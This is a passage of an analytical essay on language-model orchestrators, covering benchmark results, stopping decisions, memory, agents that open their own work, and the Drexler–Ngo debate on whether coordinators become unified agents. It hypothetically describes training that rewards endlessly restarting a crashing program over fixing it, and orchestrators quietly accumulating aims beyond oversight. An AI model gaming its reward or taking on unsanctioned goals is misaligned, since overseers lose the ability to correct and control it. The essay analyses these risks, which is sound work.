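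A stronger general model isn't always a better orchestrator. Nielsen and colleagues put GPT-5 in the Conductor's place and gave it the same seven workers. It averaged 60.0 on four tests, while their figures give GPT-5 working alone an average of 72.2 on the same tests. It relied too much on weak workers, for example by giving the final check to a small open model, which spoiled the answer's format. When limited to the three commercial workers, GPT-5 averaged 70.0 as orchestrator and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.6.

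The trained Conductor averaged 75.6, and most of its lead over Gemini came from LiveCodeBench, where it scored 83.9 to Gemini's 70.3. It had trained on an earlier version of that test. On the other three tests, which were new to it, it averaged 72.9 to Gemini's 72.0. Much of what the Conductor learned in training was probably which workers do well on familiar problems. A more intelligent model would also need to learn this from experience.

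In another experiment, every worker was GPT-5, so the Conductor could only arrange the work and write instructions. This version averaged 69.8 on the three new tests, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 alone and 72.9 for the Conductor when it could choose its workers freely. Of the total gain of 4.3 points, about 1.2 came from the arrangement, the instructions and the extra calls, and the rest came from mixing models. An orchestrator is therefore likely to help less at a company that uses one model for everything.

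Being able to revise the plan mattered more. When Liu and colleagues removed the milestones from E3-Orch, the orchestrator had to plan the whole task at the start, as Bernstein's planning model does. Scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in simulated household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 in research, while token costs rose by between 27 and 85 percent. Part of the drop in scores may come from having fewer decisions to compare in training once the milestones were gone, but the result is consistent with the earlier concern about plans made in advance.

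### Learning when to stop

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. The survey covers 84 selected works up to May 4, 2026. Zhang found methods that address the first four decisions, but none that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. The systems stopped when something outside them confirmed the answer, or when they reached a fixed number of steps. The selection isn't exhaustive, so he may have missed some work.

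Several systems learn indirectly when to stop. AOrchestra's small model learned by copying its teacher's decisions to finish. One version of the Conductor can read the result of its first plan, then either return it or write another plan, up to a set limit. The reward for the final answer shapes this choice, but there is no separate reward for stopping at the right moment. This version gained 2.2 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test with 148 problems, with less than twice as many calls. It switched to Claude and Gemini after GPT-5 did badly there.

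It is hard to assign credit for these decisions because training data includes only what happened. If an orchestrator starts a subagent and the task succeeds, the data doesn't show whether it would have succeeded anyway. Zhang describes how Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, handles this problem when training its orchestrator, which the company says can direct up to 100 subagents. Early in training, the orchestrator gets extra rewards for working in parallel and for avoiding pointless subagents, and both rewards later fade to zero. Without the reward for parallel work, the orchestrator can fall back on doing everything itself.

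Stopping is easier to learn about in one respect, because training can run a task to the end and then evaluate earlier stopping points. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) does this with a separate controller. Training runs every planned step, then compares the partial result at each point with the full run on both accuracy and time. The controller learns to predict this difference. In use, it decides after each step whether to skip the remaining ones, and it can do so when it predicts that the partial result is preferable.

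This is an explicitly trained stopping rule, which the survey had not found. But the controller is separate from the orchestrator and starts learning after the orchestrator has been trained with reinforcement learning. E3-Orch, published at the end of September, lets the orchestrator itself decide whether to begin another round, but its training directly optimizes only the milestones and plans.

Even an indirect reward for saving money can affect how long an orchestrator works. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, token costs rose by 24 to 82 percent, while scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Rewarding only right answers does nothing to discourage extra work that doesn't improve the results. Anthropic's early agents also did such work, without having been trained this way.

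### Tasks that end and a shop that stays open

In all these tests, the orchestrator receives one question with a known answer and must finish within a limit such as five steps or ten delegations. No new problem arrives while it works. Of the shop's seven functions, it practices splitting, assigning, checking and stopping, but it doesn't have to notice a fault, dismiss a false alarm or choose between two unrelated emergencies. A high score on GAIA is therefore weak evidence that a model should run the shop at night.

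The shop would also change its workers over time, and what the Conductor learned about GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would become less useful once they were replaced. E3-Orch handles such changes better because its input includes a description of each worker's abilities and cost. When Liu and colleagues added a third, larger worker after training, the GAIA score rose from 20.5 to 23.1. But they assume the descriptions are accurate and stay that way, and a business would need someone to keep them up to date.

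A maintenance goal causes a more basic problem for training, because it has no final result to reward. The latency controller learns by comparing a partial run with a complete one, but the shop never completes a run. The company would have to choose when to measure success.

Suppose training rewards the orchestrator if payments are working an hour after an alarm. The payment program has a memory leak that crashes it every eight hours. Restarting it takes one minute and earns the full reward each time. Finding and fixing the leak takes a day and might earn nothing within the hour. Training would therefore favor restarting the program three times a day indefinitely over fixing the leak.

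If the company measures success over a month instead, constant restarts score worse and the repair scores better. But one score then covers thousands of decisions, and Zhang points out that assigning credit gets harder as runs get longer. The longer period also rewards different abilities. An orchestrator could raise its monthly score by remembering past crashes, predicting the next one, and starting a repair before any alarm goes off.

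## Memory across tasks and the authority to start new work

Finding the leak in the payment program requires a record that the program crashed at two, at ten and again at six. The workers that restart it don't have this record, because each of them handles one crash and shuts down. The orchestrator can keep one, because it was running during all three crashes.

### Why state collects in the orchestrator

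The orchestrator keeps running after each task ends, sees every result, and decides what to tell the next worker. If it tells a worker that a program has crashed three times today at eight-hour intervals, the worker may look for a resource leak. If it leaves this out, the worker restarts the program and reports success. The orchestrator's memory therefore affects the work even when its workers are much more capable than it is.

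Symphony's dispatcher outlives its workers too, but it records only the status of each ticket, not details of the work itself. A language-model orchestrator's memory is mainly its context, the text it receives as input for each decision. Whatever a worker returns goes into that text and normally stays there.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes an orchestrator that took too much into its context. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to rework part of a program with four subagents. When three had finished and the fourth was still running, the orchestrator suggested checking on the agents, and he agreed. It pulled in a subagent's entire transcript rather than a short status report, adding tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output to its own context. It did the same on a second status check.

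Garg asked the orchestrator to critique its own delegation, and it rated the status checks as more wasteful than the work the four subagents had duplicated. He saw the transcripts arrive but had no token counts to confirm the ranking, so he treats it as the orchestrator's opinion.

Garg argues that the transcripts did two kinds of harm. They stayed in the context, so the model carried them into every later decision. They also made it harder for the model to pick out what mattered, which a larger context wouldn't solve because it can happen even when there is plenty of room left. Garg's evidence is a few of his own sessions, but the AOrchestra experiment gives him some support, since its subagents did better with selected context than with everything the orchestrator had seen. However, that experiment tested subagents on single questions, not an orchestrator over a long session.

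Garg values subagents mainly for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context. Failed attempts and repeated file reads stay with the disposable subagent, while the orchestrator keeps the decisions and the reasons for them.

This also affects how long an orchestrator can run. Suppose each of the shop's workers produces a 30,000-token transcript and the orchestrator's context holds 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator has room for six tasks if it takes in whole transcripts, but 400 if each worker returns a 500-token summary. Delegation thus protects the orchestrator's overview and makes a longer-lived coordinator practical. But the overview then depends on what the workers include in their summaries. If they all leave out that memory use was climbing before the crash, the orchestrator won't find the leak either.

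An orchestrator that holds less detail may still need to understand as much. Two of Garg's subagents were working on different files in the same part of the program, so both had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions first. He concluded that tasks requiring the same understanding should usually go to one worker. To follow that advice, an orchestrator has to know what a worker must understand for each task. Garg also found that his subagents didn't pick up the coding guidance he had loaded in the main session unless the orchestrator passed it on.

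Some workers do remember earlier tasks. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a system in which a subagent keeps its earlier conversation until someone archives it, so the orchestrator can send it a follow-up. This spreads memory across subagents, but the orchestrator still decides which one to consult. Claude can also write a program that passes results directly from one agent to another, so they never enter the orchestrator's context.

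Coordinators already run for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which hundreds of agents divided into planners, workers and judges ran for days. Cursor later launched Projects, whose coordinator writes no code. Robbins and Lindh write in the company's announcement, *Introducing Projects*, that the coordinator maintains context over months. Its agents add what they learn to shared files, and the company says this makes the coordinator more effective over time.

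### Agents that open new work

An orchestrator can remember a great deal and still wait for someone to give it each job. In late 2026, some users and companies described setups where agents also open new threads, message each other and run on schedules.

In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes how he coordinates agents at Cindori, a Mac app company where he is the only person. He used to relay all information between the agents himself, copying bug reports from the customer support thread into a coding thread and trying to remember which agent was changing which code. When OpenAI's Codex app began letting threads start and message other threads, he gave each project an orchestrator that doesn't build anything. The other threads report questions and follow-up work to the orchestrator, which brings them to him and keeps a list of current priorities on GitHub.

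Groth later moved this arrangement to Claude. Each main product now has its own orchestrator, as do marketing and customer support, and each orchestrator assigns every separate outcome, such as a bug fix, to one agent. A higher-level orchestrator sends new work to the right place, keeps a company-wide list of open work, follows up on stalled work, and writes Groth a digest each morning. Other agents run on a schedule, for example to go through crash reports. Groth still makes the decisions about taste, direction and money.

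He reports 2,028 commits (saved changes) to one app, Backdrop, in two weeks, compared with 363 from January to early September. The comparison overstates his gain, because commits measure activity rather than value and he used to work for a day or more before saving. His figures for merged changes are more useful for judging oversight. In five days, 662 sets of changes were merged into his other main app, Sensei, or about 132 a day. Reading each for five minutes would take 11 hours a day. In his system a fresh agent reviews the work, and it presumably does most of the checking.

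*Orchestrate Your Coding Agents with Bitrig* (Macomber, 2026) is a vendor's account of its own product. When one of Bitrig's agents comes across an unrelated bug, Macomber tells it to investigate in a new workspace. The agent collects what it knows about the bug and starts another agent on it. The first agent writes the instructions, but Macomber still decides whether the bug deserves a task.

A colleague of Macomber's has a scheduled agent with more freedom. It measures Bitrig's performance, and if something looks suspicious, it opens a workspace to investigate and fix the problem. Otherwise, it logs the result and archives itself. This is close to unprompted search, the most demanding level of triage, although a person chose what the agent would measure.

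Cursor's coordinator can also start work when a bug is reported. Users can connect it to a channel where colleagues report bugs, and Cursor says it then delegates work each time a report comes in. Robbins and Lindh describe a colleague's coordinator that scans every proposed code change for components that belong in the company's design system. When it finds the same mistake twice, it adds an automatic check for that mistake. The engineer reviewed every fix at first but now checks only where needed, and the coordinator is on track to handle 20 to 100 changes a day.

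Robbins and Lindh also present a decline in review as normal in long migrations, because the early fixes hold up. That is a sensible reason to trust the workers, but a weaker reason to trust the coordinator's choice of tasks, since a fix can hold up even if nobody needed it.

Companies set different limits on this authority. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, a Codex app user must explicitly ask for a separate background thread. Anthropic's system lets the agent decide whether and when to start a program that runs many other agents. A developer can instruct the agent to describe the plan first and wait for approval, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces the instruction.

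### How bounded tasks add up to unbounded work

Macomber says that when he works with agents, "Every task uncovers a few more." Most of these will stay on a list if a person has to start each one, but if agents can start them, the number of follow-ups per task determines how much work there will be.

Suppose each task creates m further tasks on average. One task then leads to m follow-ups, which lead to m² more, and so on. For m below 1, the expected total, including the first task, is

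1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The last column of the table applies this to the shop's 20 real problems a day.

| Follow-ups per task (m) | Expected total from one task | Tasks from 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit | No finite limit |

The expected total is very sensitive to m when m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.90 to 0.95 adds one follow-up for every 20 tasks, which a company would hardly notice, but it doubles the expected total from 10 to 20. At m = 1, each round adds one expected task, so the expected total grows without limit, although a particular chain may still die out by chance. At m = 1.1, the expected total after 50 rounds is about 1,280.

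Every task in such a chain can be properly bounded. One worker repairs the payment page and reports an outdated software library. Another updates the library within its ten minutes and reports two failing tests. A third fixes the tests and notices that the help page describes the old behavior. Each worker stays within its limits and shuts down on time, but those limits don't apply to the chain as a whole.

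When m is below 1, the formula also implies that people and alarms supply a share 1 − m of all tasks, and earlier tasks supply the rest. At m = 0.95, the system itself creates 19 out of every 20 tasks, even though each chain of tasks began with a real problem.

The calculation assumes that m stays the same however much work the system has already done. If the workers are clearing a fixed stock of old bugs, m should fall as the bugs run out. But repairs can introduce new bugs, and there is always something left to do under an instruction such as "improve code quality".

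The average number of follow-ups per task, m, also counts all tasks equally, whatever their size. If each follow-up takes half as much effort as the task that created it, then with m = 1.5 the total effort is 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 times that of the first task, even though the number of tasks has no limit. m also doesn't measure how quickly tasks are added, and a chain that adds one task a year would not be a concern.

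A company could estimate its own m if it recorded which task led to which. Beads, an issue tracker that Steve Yegge built for coding agents, can record this by marking a task as discovered from another, according to a third-party summary of Yegge's work.

Approval multiplies m by the share of proposed tasks that people accept. Suppose the shop's workers propose 1.5 follow-ups per task. If an engineer accepts half of them, m is 0.75 and the expected total is 4. If she accepts 60 percent, m is 0.9 and the total is 10. At 70 percent, m is 1.05 and the total has no limit. Approval therefore limits the total only if she keeps rejecting enough proposals, and even at 50 percent she has 120 to read each day. Garg considered approving every launch of subagents himself but decided against it, partly because he expected to end up approving them without thinking. He kept a confirmation step for larger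 batches and for cases where it's unclear which agent owns a file.

Removing duplicates lowers m in the same way. If a quarter of the proposals repeat existing tasks, removing them reduces an m of 1.2 to 0.9. This probably helps more as the list of open tasks grows, since workers in the same code will keep finding the same bugs. However, someone or something has to remember the open tasks and recognize when two descriptions refer to the same fault. If the orchestrator does this, it needs more memory and has to make more judgments, even though the purpose was to limit its workload. It can also discard a real problem because it looks like an old one.

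A budget doesn't change m until the money runs out, when m drops to zero. To work, the budget must cover the whole chain, not each worker separately. Anthropic lets developers cap spending for an entire session. Its system also allows at most 25 subagent threads at a time and doesn't let subagents delegate further, but neither rule limits the total number of tasks, because the orchestrator can keep sending new ones to existing subagents. A daily limit restricts only the pace. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel AI Workers Hands-Free* reports a cap of 200 new threads a day per account, which permits 73,000 a year.

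Driving m to zero isn't a sensible aim either, since workers would then never act on the faults they notice. Some follow-ups may be worth more than the original task, as fixing the leak is worth more than another restart.

### Facts, aims and permission

"Memory" can mean remembering facts or remembering unfinished aims, and an orchestrator can have either without being allowed to act on it. In the shop, the orchestrator might remember that the payment program crashes every eight hours, or that somebody still has to find the leak. With permission to act, it may start a worker on finding the leak even when no alarm is sounding and nobody has asked.

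An orchestrator that remembers only the facts can brief the next worker well, but it will do nothing about the problem between crashes. If it also remembers the aim, it can remind the engineer every morning. To pursue the repair on its own, it also needs the authority to start new work. With all three, it can return to the same project for weeks, using one bounded worker after another.

Codex keeps remembered facts separate from unfinished aims. Its Memories hold facts such as project conventions and known pitfalls. Its Goals hold the unfinished aims, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that each Goal belongs to one thread and is not part of any global memory. A Goal might be to get a checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds, by a stated measure, without breaking the tests. After each turn, Codex checks the evidence and continues if the Goal isn't met, the budget allows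 it and no user input is waiting. The model can start a Goal and, when the evidence supports it, mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one. Separate settings determine which commands need approval and which files and networks Codex can reach.

This kind of Goal is an achievement goal, so it is complete when the page reaches 119 milliseconds, even if the page slows down again the following week. But Codex can wake a thread on a schedule with its context intact. If a user schedules a weekly check and instructs the thread to start a new Goal whenever the page is too slow, the schedule and the Goals together work as a maintenance goal, although each Goal still ends.

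Claude Code has a similar command, but a separate model does the checking. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a small, fast model that decides after each turn whether the condition has been met, and Claude continues if it hasn't. A separate model may be less likely to accept the worker's claim of success, but a small one could also miss faults that the worker would recognize.

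Calling a tool "memory" can hide whether it stores facts or aims. The description of Beads calls it "persistent, structured memory", but much of what it stores is open work and the order in which to do it. A company that installs such a tool because its agents forget things may also give them a list of aims to pursue.

The table compares the reported systems.

| System | Facts it keeps | Unfinished aims it keeps | Authority to start work |
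|---|---|---|---|
| Garg's sessions | The session's context, plus standing rules he writes | The current work, within a session | Starts small batches of subagents and asks about larger ones |
| Groth's company | Project records on GitHub | Priority lists for projects and the company | Assigns work to agents and brings decisions to Groth |
| Bitrig | Old conversations that agents can search | Conversations scheduled to resume | Usually on a user's instruction, but one scheduled agent opens its own investigations |
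| Cursor Projects | Shared files that grow over months | Long migrations and standing instructions | Acts on chosen signals without a prompt |
| Claude Code Projects | Memory shared between sessions | Parked threads that return at a set time | Divides a user's request among threads and directs them |
| Codex | Memories | Goals, each tied to one thread | Continues an active Goal, but needs a request for a separate background thread |

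Cursor Projects comes closest to having all three with no time limit. Groth's arrangement has them too, though he keeps some decisions for himself. The aims in these systems mostly started with people. A user told Cursor's coordinator to look after the design system, and Groth sets the direction of his company. The coordinators set smaller aims within those, as does the Bitrig agent that opens its own investigations, on a smaller scale.

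Where a system stores its aims affects how easily people can remove them. Groth switched his arrangement from Codex to Claude, and within about a week all the proposed changes to Backdrop were coming from the new agents. He says the setup was the same and credits the improvement to the model. A priority list on GitHub doesn't depend on which model reads it, so replacing or restarting an orchestrator doesn't necessarily end its projects. To end them, someone has to delete the items from the list. That is easy when the list is a page people can read, but much harder when the aims are scattered through months of notes and conversations that only the agents open.

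## Whether the coordinating layer becomes a unified agent

An orchestrator that keeps aims for months and starts work on them looks a good deal like the unified agent that comprehensive AI services was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument that orchestrators tend to end up this way has four premises:

1. Keeping an operation going indefinitely requires triage and ranking.
2. Triage and ranking, done well, require broad knowledge, memory and a common measure of value.
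3. Competition rewards companies whose systems do them well.
4. A component with broad knowledge, memory, a common measure of value and the authority to start work is a unified agent.

If all four are true, competition will push the coordinating layer towards becoming a unified agent, whatever its designers intended.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar argument in *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019, after several conversations with Drexler. He supposes that engineers have built many effective, safely bounded modules. Something must still combine them to perform new tasks, and Ngo thinks this component, which he calls an overseer, would need a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training would probably involve arbitrarily long episodes, whereas a translation service can finish one sentence before starting the next.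 Ngo concludes that the overseer may be dangerous if it is goal-oriented, because it could then use the modules to fulfil its goals.

### Which upkeep needs judgment

"Keep the shop running" requires triage and ranking because it is broad, covering payments, page speed, disk space and whatever breaks next. A thermostat's job is also endless, but it can keep a room at 20 degrees for decades without triage or ranking, since it measures one thing and has one response.

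The shop could replace its broad goal with many narrow ones, each with its own simple controller. This works as long as the narrow systems don't interfere with each other. When thirty workers respond to the same database failure, for example, something has to monitor them together.

A company still has to rank its problems even if AI workers are cheap enough to start one on every problem at once, because the workers compete for some things that money can't buy. Two workers can't safely rebuild the same database at the same time, and if a repair would take the payment page offline, someone must decide whether the repair can wait until midnight. Sending a worker to every alarm doesn't remove triage either, because each worker then has to decide whether its alarm is real.

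An operation as broad as the shop therefore does need both functions, even if people perform part of them in advance.

### What a coordinator has to know

Drexler's reply about knowledge starts from how companies divide labor. Drexler argues that merging the daily work of organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and customer relations staff would bring little benefit. The knowledge needed to manage across their tasks, for example to develop and run a chemical-processing system, has only limited overlap with the knowledge needed to do them.

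This is true of most managers, but they still know a lot, just about different things than the specialists do. A plant manager can't design a reactor, but she has to know that a new solvent needs different pumps, that the pumps will use up the repair budget, and that one large customer has banned the solvent. Each of these facts connects two departments, and perhaps neither has a reason to know it.

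With n services, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. Ten services make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, but if each of the hundred interacts with only three others, only 150 pairs matter. Drexler expects most bodies of knowledge to be loosely coupled like this, and he is probably right about chemistry and customer relations. The shop's services share one database, one budget and one set of customers, so its coordinator needs to know about more of the pairs.

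Drexler also argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task makes it narrower. Unneeded abilities cost money, so developers who care about cost will end up with a system that lacks them. An efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a vehicle's path. This effect is much weaker for an orchestrator, because far more is relevant to its task. A public holiday, a supplier's bankruptcy or an unhappy engineer could each change which problem should come first. Cutting costs would therefore still leave the shop's orchestrator with detailed knowledge of the business, though not of rocket design.

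The memory leak and the competing repairs showed that the case for memory and a common measure of value is about as strong. The owners can supply the measure themselves as a table of weights, but only for the kinds of problem they have thought of.

### One coordinator or several

The coordinating layer doesn't necessarily need one component that has all the knowledge and makes all the decisions. Ngo guesses that Drexler would describe the overseer as a collection of bounded services. He writes that the real disagreement would then be about how competitive a divided overseer could be.

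Whether the coordinating layer becomes a unified agent seems to depend on how much information its parts have to exchange. Suppose the shop's triage service reports that a payment alarm has a 50 percent chance of being false. The ranking service can use this number to decide whether a 15-minute check is worthwhile. It doesn't need the reasoning behind the estimate, so splitting the work between the two services has almost no disadvantage here.

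Suppose three reports arrive in an hour: slow product pages, rising memory use, and a complaint that photographs won't load. All three result from a marketing email that brought in ten times the usual number of visitors. A service that assesses each report separately won't find this cause, and short messages between services wouldn't convey it, because no service has enough information to pick out the details that matter. Something has to read all three reports together. Ngo's example is the commentary he was writing on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that job.

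Ngo predicted that modules whose roles and connections people can understand would compete poorly with modules learned without that restriction. So far, though, language-model orchestrators have done fairly well with instructions in ordinary English. He also predicted that if many services needed the same mental faculties, unifying them in one system would be more efficient. This has largely happened, and developers now use the same general model for translation, programming and customer support, which Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide.

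Using the same model for two jobs doesn't by itself merge them, though. The shop can run separate copies of one model as its triage agent and its disk worker, each with its own instructions and records, and neither copy needs any information about the other. But their judgments are less independent, since two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Many published designs give one orchestrator most of the coordinating work. In *LIFE* (2026), a single orchestrator breaks down requests, chooses tools, manages budgets, and decides when to stop, escalate or prioritize competing objectives. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes a tree of agents in which the top orchestrator sets the goal in response to user or system demands and keeps the global view. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing fixed workflow programs with an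 orchestrator that reasons about a high-level goal and picks services as it goes, though it acknowledges that this raises basic questions about safety and auditing. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) places the value of agents in this same role, as "adaptive coordinators" above deterministic services. These designs suggest that engineers tend to start with a single coordinator, but they are not evidence that it works better than a divided one.

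### Many agents behind one window

Drexler's second reply is that a group of rational agents need not behave like one larger agent. People in AI safety have often assumed that it will, but Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and a group of them need not maximize anything.

For example, suppose three services each rank the shop's open jobs, one by lost sales, one by technical risk and one by complaints.

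| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Payments | Disk | Slow pages |
| Technical risk | Disk | Slow pages | Payments |
| Complaints | Slow pages | Payments | Disk |

Each service has consistent preferences, but by two votes to one the group prefers payments to the disk, the disk to slow pages, and slow pages to payments. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to give each job a higher number than the next all the way around this circle.

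But the shop has only one free worker, so something must choose which job goes first. A simple rule, such as oldest ticket first, can do this without ranking the jobs by value. If an orchestrator chooses using its own weights, the whole system will consistently favor whatever the orchestrator favors. Drexler's point therefore holds for a group of services with a simple tie-breaker, but it holds less well as the tie-breaker uses more judgment.

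Drexler also raises an objection he considers more fundamental. Treating several agents as a single entity assumes a restriction on communication that doesn't exist, because a client can choose to talk to one agent or to its competitor. In many current systems, however, designers have imposed such a restriction by routing communication through the orchestrator. The shop's engineers can partly remove it by reading the workers' own reports, but only if they have the time and know which reports to read.

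Some designers want a unified system. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) gives an insurance company's orchestrator the job of making the whole AI system behave "like one coordinated organisation". The paper also defines a common objective as the sum of all the agents' expected utilities.

### What competition rewards

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave the actions to people, with "agent AIs", which act. He thinks customers will prefer agents because people rarely want advice for its own sake. For example, a driver would rather be at her destination than have excellent directions to it.

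Branwen also appeals to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from improving one of its steps. If a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, improving the rest can at most double its speed. Suppose an alarm in the shop takes an hour to resolve, with 45 minutes of waiting for an engineer to choose a response and 15 minutes of repair. Workers that make the repair ten times faster cut the total only to 46.5 minutes, and the engineer's share rises from 75 to 97 percent.

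Letting the orchestrator choose at once would have cut the original hour to 15 minutes. With the faster workers, it would cut the total from 46.5 minutes to 1.5. Improving the workers therefore increases the pressure to automate coordination, even if nobody has improved the orchestrator. Branwen's argument is about AI systems in general, but it applies especially to whoever chooses the repair after an alarm.

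Ngo thinks this pressure reaches even the chief executive, because a company has no reason to keep her if she can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. He expects the narrow systems to merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions, but that doesn't cover the shop's night-time decisions, which are hardly strategic.

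Branwen also argues from intelligence that an agent should do at least as well as a tool where action is useless, because it can decline to act, and better where action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. An orchestrator that is free to start work can do worse than a plain dispatcher until someone teaches it when not to. Anthropic's first research orchestrators, for example, started 50 subagents for simple questions.

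One of Branwen's examples even supports the case for simple dispatchers. Suppose n jobs go to n queues. If each job joins a queue at random, the longest delay grows roughly in proportion to log n / log log n. If each job joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, the longest delay grows only in proportion to log log n. Comparing three or more queues brings little further improvement. Branwen uses this result to show that the power to choose is valuable. It is, but a dispatcher can compare two queue lengths without knowledge, memory or a view of what matters. Competition rewards good choices, but for some choices a trivial rule is enough to get most of the benefit.

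Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex finds much of Drexler's picture convincing. His *Book Review* of the 2019 report notes that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. He still has three doubts. Planning a defense against nuclear attack, for which there are few past examples, may take common sense drawn from many fields. Agents might turn out to be easier to train than services. And it may be hard to separate thinking from agency, because thinking well involves deciding where to look and whom to ask. Drexler answers the first doubt by saying that broad reasoning would still be a service. Alexander expects pressure to build agents eventually because he thinks they would be more effective, and he admits that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

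Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report in 2019, thought the services model was more likely than any single alternative because it extends existing trends, but not more likely than all the alternatives combined. In the discussion that followed, he said that unified agents seem to work better than collections of services. He also predicted that if someone discovered a single, very general learning method, someone would use it to build an agent to capture economic gains that services had not yet achieved.

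Most of these objections are about services in general:

| Objection | Critic | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Combining modules takes broad understanding and long training episodes | Ngo | The coordinator |
| People slow the system down, so companies will remove them | Ngo, Branwen | Services in general, but coordination most of all |
| Many tasks don't divide cleanly | Ngo | Services in general, including a divided coordinator |
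| Shared abilities favor one system | Ngo | Services in general |
| Systems that choose their own data and actions perform better | Branwen, Alexander | Services in general |
| Agents may be easier to train | Alexander | Services in general |
| Unified agents seem to work better | Shah | Services in general |

A reader could reject everything in the table about services in general and still worry about the coordinator. She might think that translation, chemistry and disk repair will remain separate services forever, but that the component directing them won't stay simple.

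Drexler responds to the economic arguments by saying that customers want results. He argues that military and commercial competition reward concrete services, and that if a collection of services can do whatever an agent can, nobody has a compelling practical reason to build the agent. This is a good answer to the claim that companies will set out to build agents. It is a weaker answer to concerns about capability creep, which can leave a company with an agent it never chose to have.

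It is unclear how large the competitive reward is. The trained orchestrators had only modest advantages over good single models, and nobody has compared them on upkeep that lasts for months. Companies will probably pay for better triage and ranking, but it is less certain that the best version will be much more capable than a simple one with good rules.

### When a capable coordinator is an agent

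Even if competition produces an orchestrator with broad knowledge, memory, a common measure of value and the authority to start work, Drexler would deny that consistent choices make it a dangerous agent, because trivial systems can also meet the usual conditions for rationality. Drexler's examples are a system that does nothing, one that is indifferent to every outcome, and one that acts only once and so cannot contradict itself.

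Drexler also says that computer systems, unlike people, don't by default act in an open world, accumulate changes over time, or pursue outcomes beyond the task in front of them. In his account, these limits make ordinary services harmless. This is persuasive for a translation service, but a persistent orchestrator lacks these limits. Cursor's project coordinator, for example, does all three things.

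The insurance design shows that knowledge and a common measure of value are not enough to make an orchestrator a unified agent. Its orchestrator monitors every other agent and has an explicit objective for the whole company. But according to *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers*, it does no optimizing itself and only acts as a "global validator" of what the other agents have chosen. A validator can still steer the company by rejecting every plan but one, but it can't pursue anything that no other agent has proposed.

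Even with the authority to start work, an orchestrator may have no plans of its own. Suppose the shop's orchestrator knows the business thoroughly, remembers every past failure, has the owners' weights, and may start any worker when an alarm sounds. Like a very good emergency service, it responds to alarms, but it isn't trying to do anything between them. If the owners switch it off for a week, that week's problems go unsolved, but no plan is interrupted because the orchestrator had none.

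A unified agent pursues connected objectives over time, so the last premise of the argument also requires aims that persist between tasks. A common measure of value may not supply them. A system that can rate outcomes could look for better ones, but Zhou and Ackerman's experiment counts against assuming that it will, since their models' detailed rankings of outcomes didn't make them work harder for the ones they ranked highly. Ngo's version of the argument avoids the problem by supposing that the overseer is goal-oriented.

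Drexler says people could combine services to produce complex agent behavior, even that of a unified AGI system. He notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and concludes that agents that emerge by accident "must be a real concern". He also thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it. To avoid risky behavior from interacting services, he calls for research on how to design stable, reliable and transparent systems, and for research that uses theories of agents to study how such systems might still come to act like agents.

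He thinks researchers would see such problems coming, because he expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, giving people long experience of them before any became catastrophic. That is plausible for failures that are easy to notice. But an orchestrator that gradually takes on more aims, each of them useful, would not look like a failure at any particular point.

Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general model still fitted AI development quite well, but he softened some of its claims. Language models had shown that one system can have very broad abilities, which weakened his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated to build. General agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought, and a language model could readily play the part of a badly behaved one.

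He also predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, direct other models, and come to work much like well-behaved general agents. He expected their structure to make them easier to monitor, correct and upgrade, and their limited goals to make failures milder. He thus conceded a good part of the argument. Drexler and Ngo agree that the coordinating layer will probably act like a general agent from the user's point of view, but they still disagree about what is behind the interface.

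### Growth in competence and growth in goals

An orchestrator's competence and its goals can expand independently. If the shop replaces only the orchestrator's model with a better one, the orchestrator makes fewer mistakes about the same alarms. If the shop instead keeps the old model but has it look for improvements every morning and act on what it finds, the orchestrator gains new aims without becoming more competent. Replacing the model might take weeks of testing, while scheduling the daily search might take one line in a settings file.

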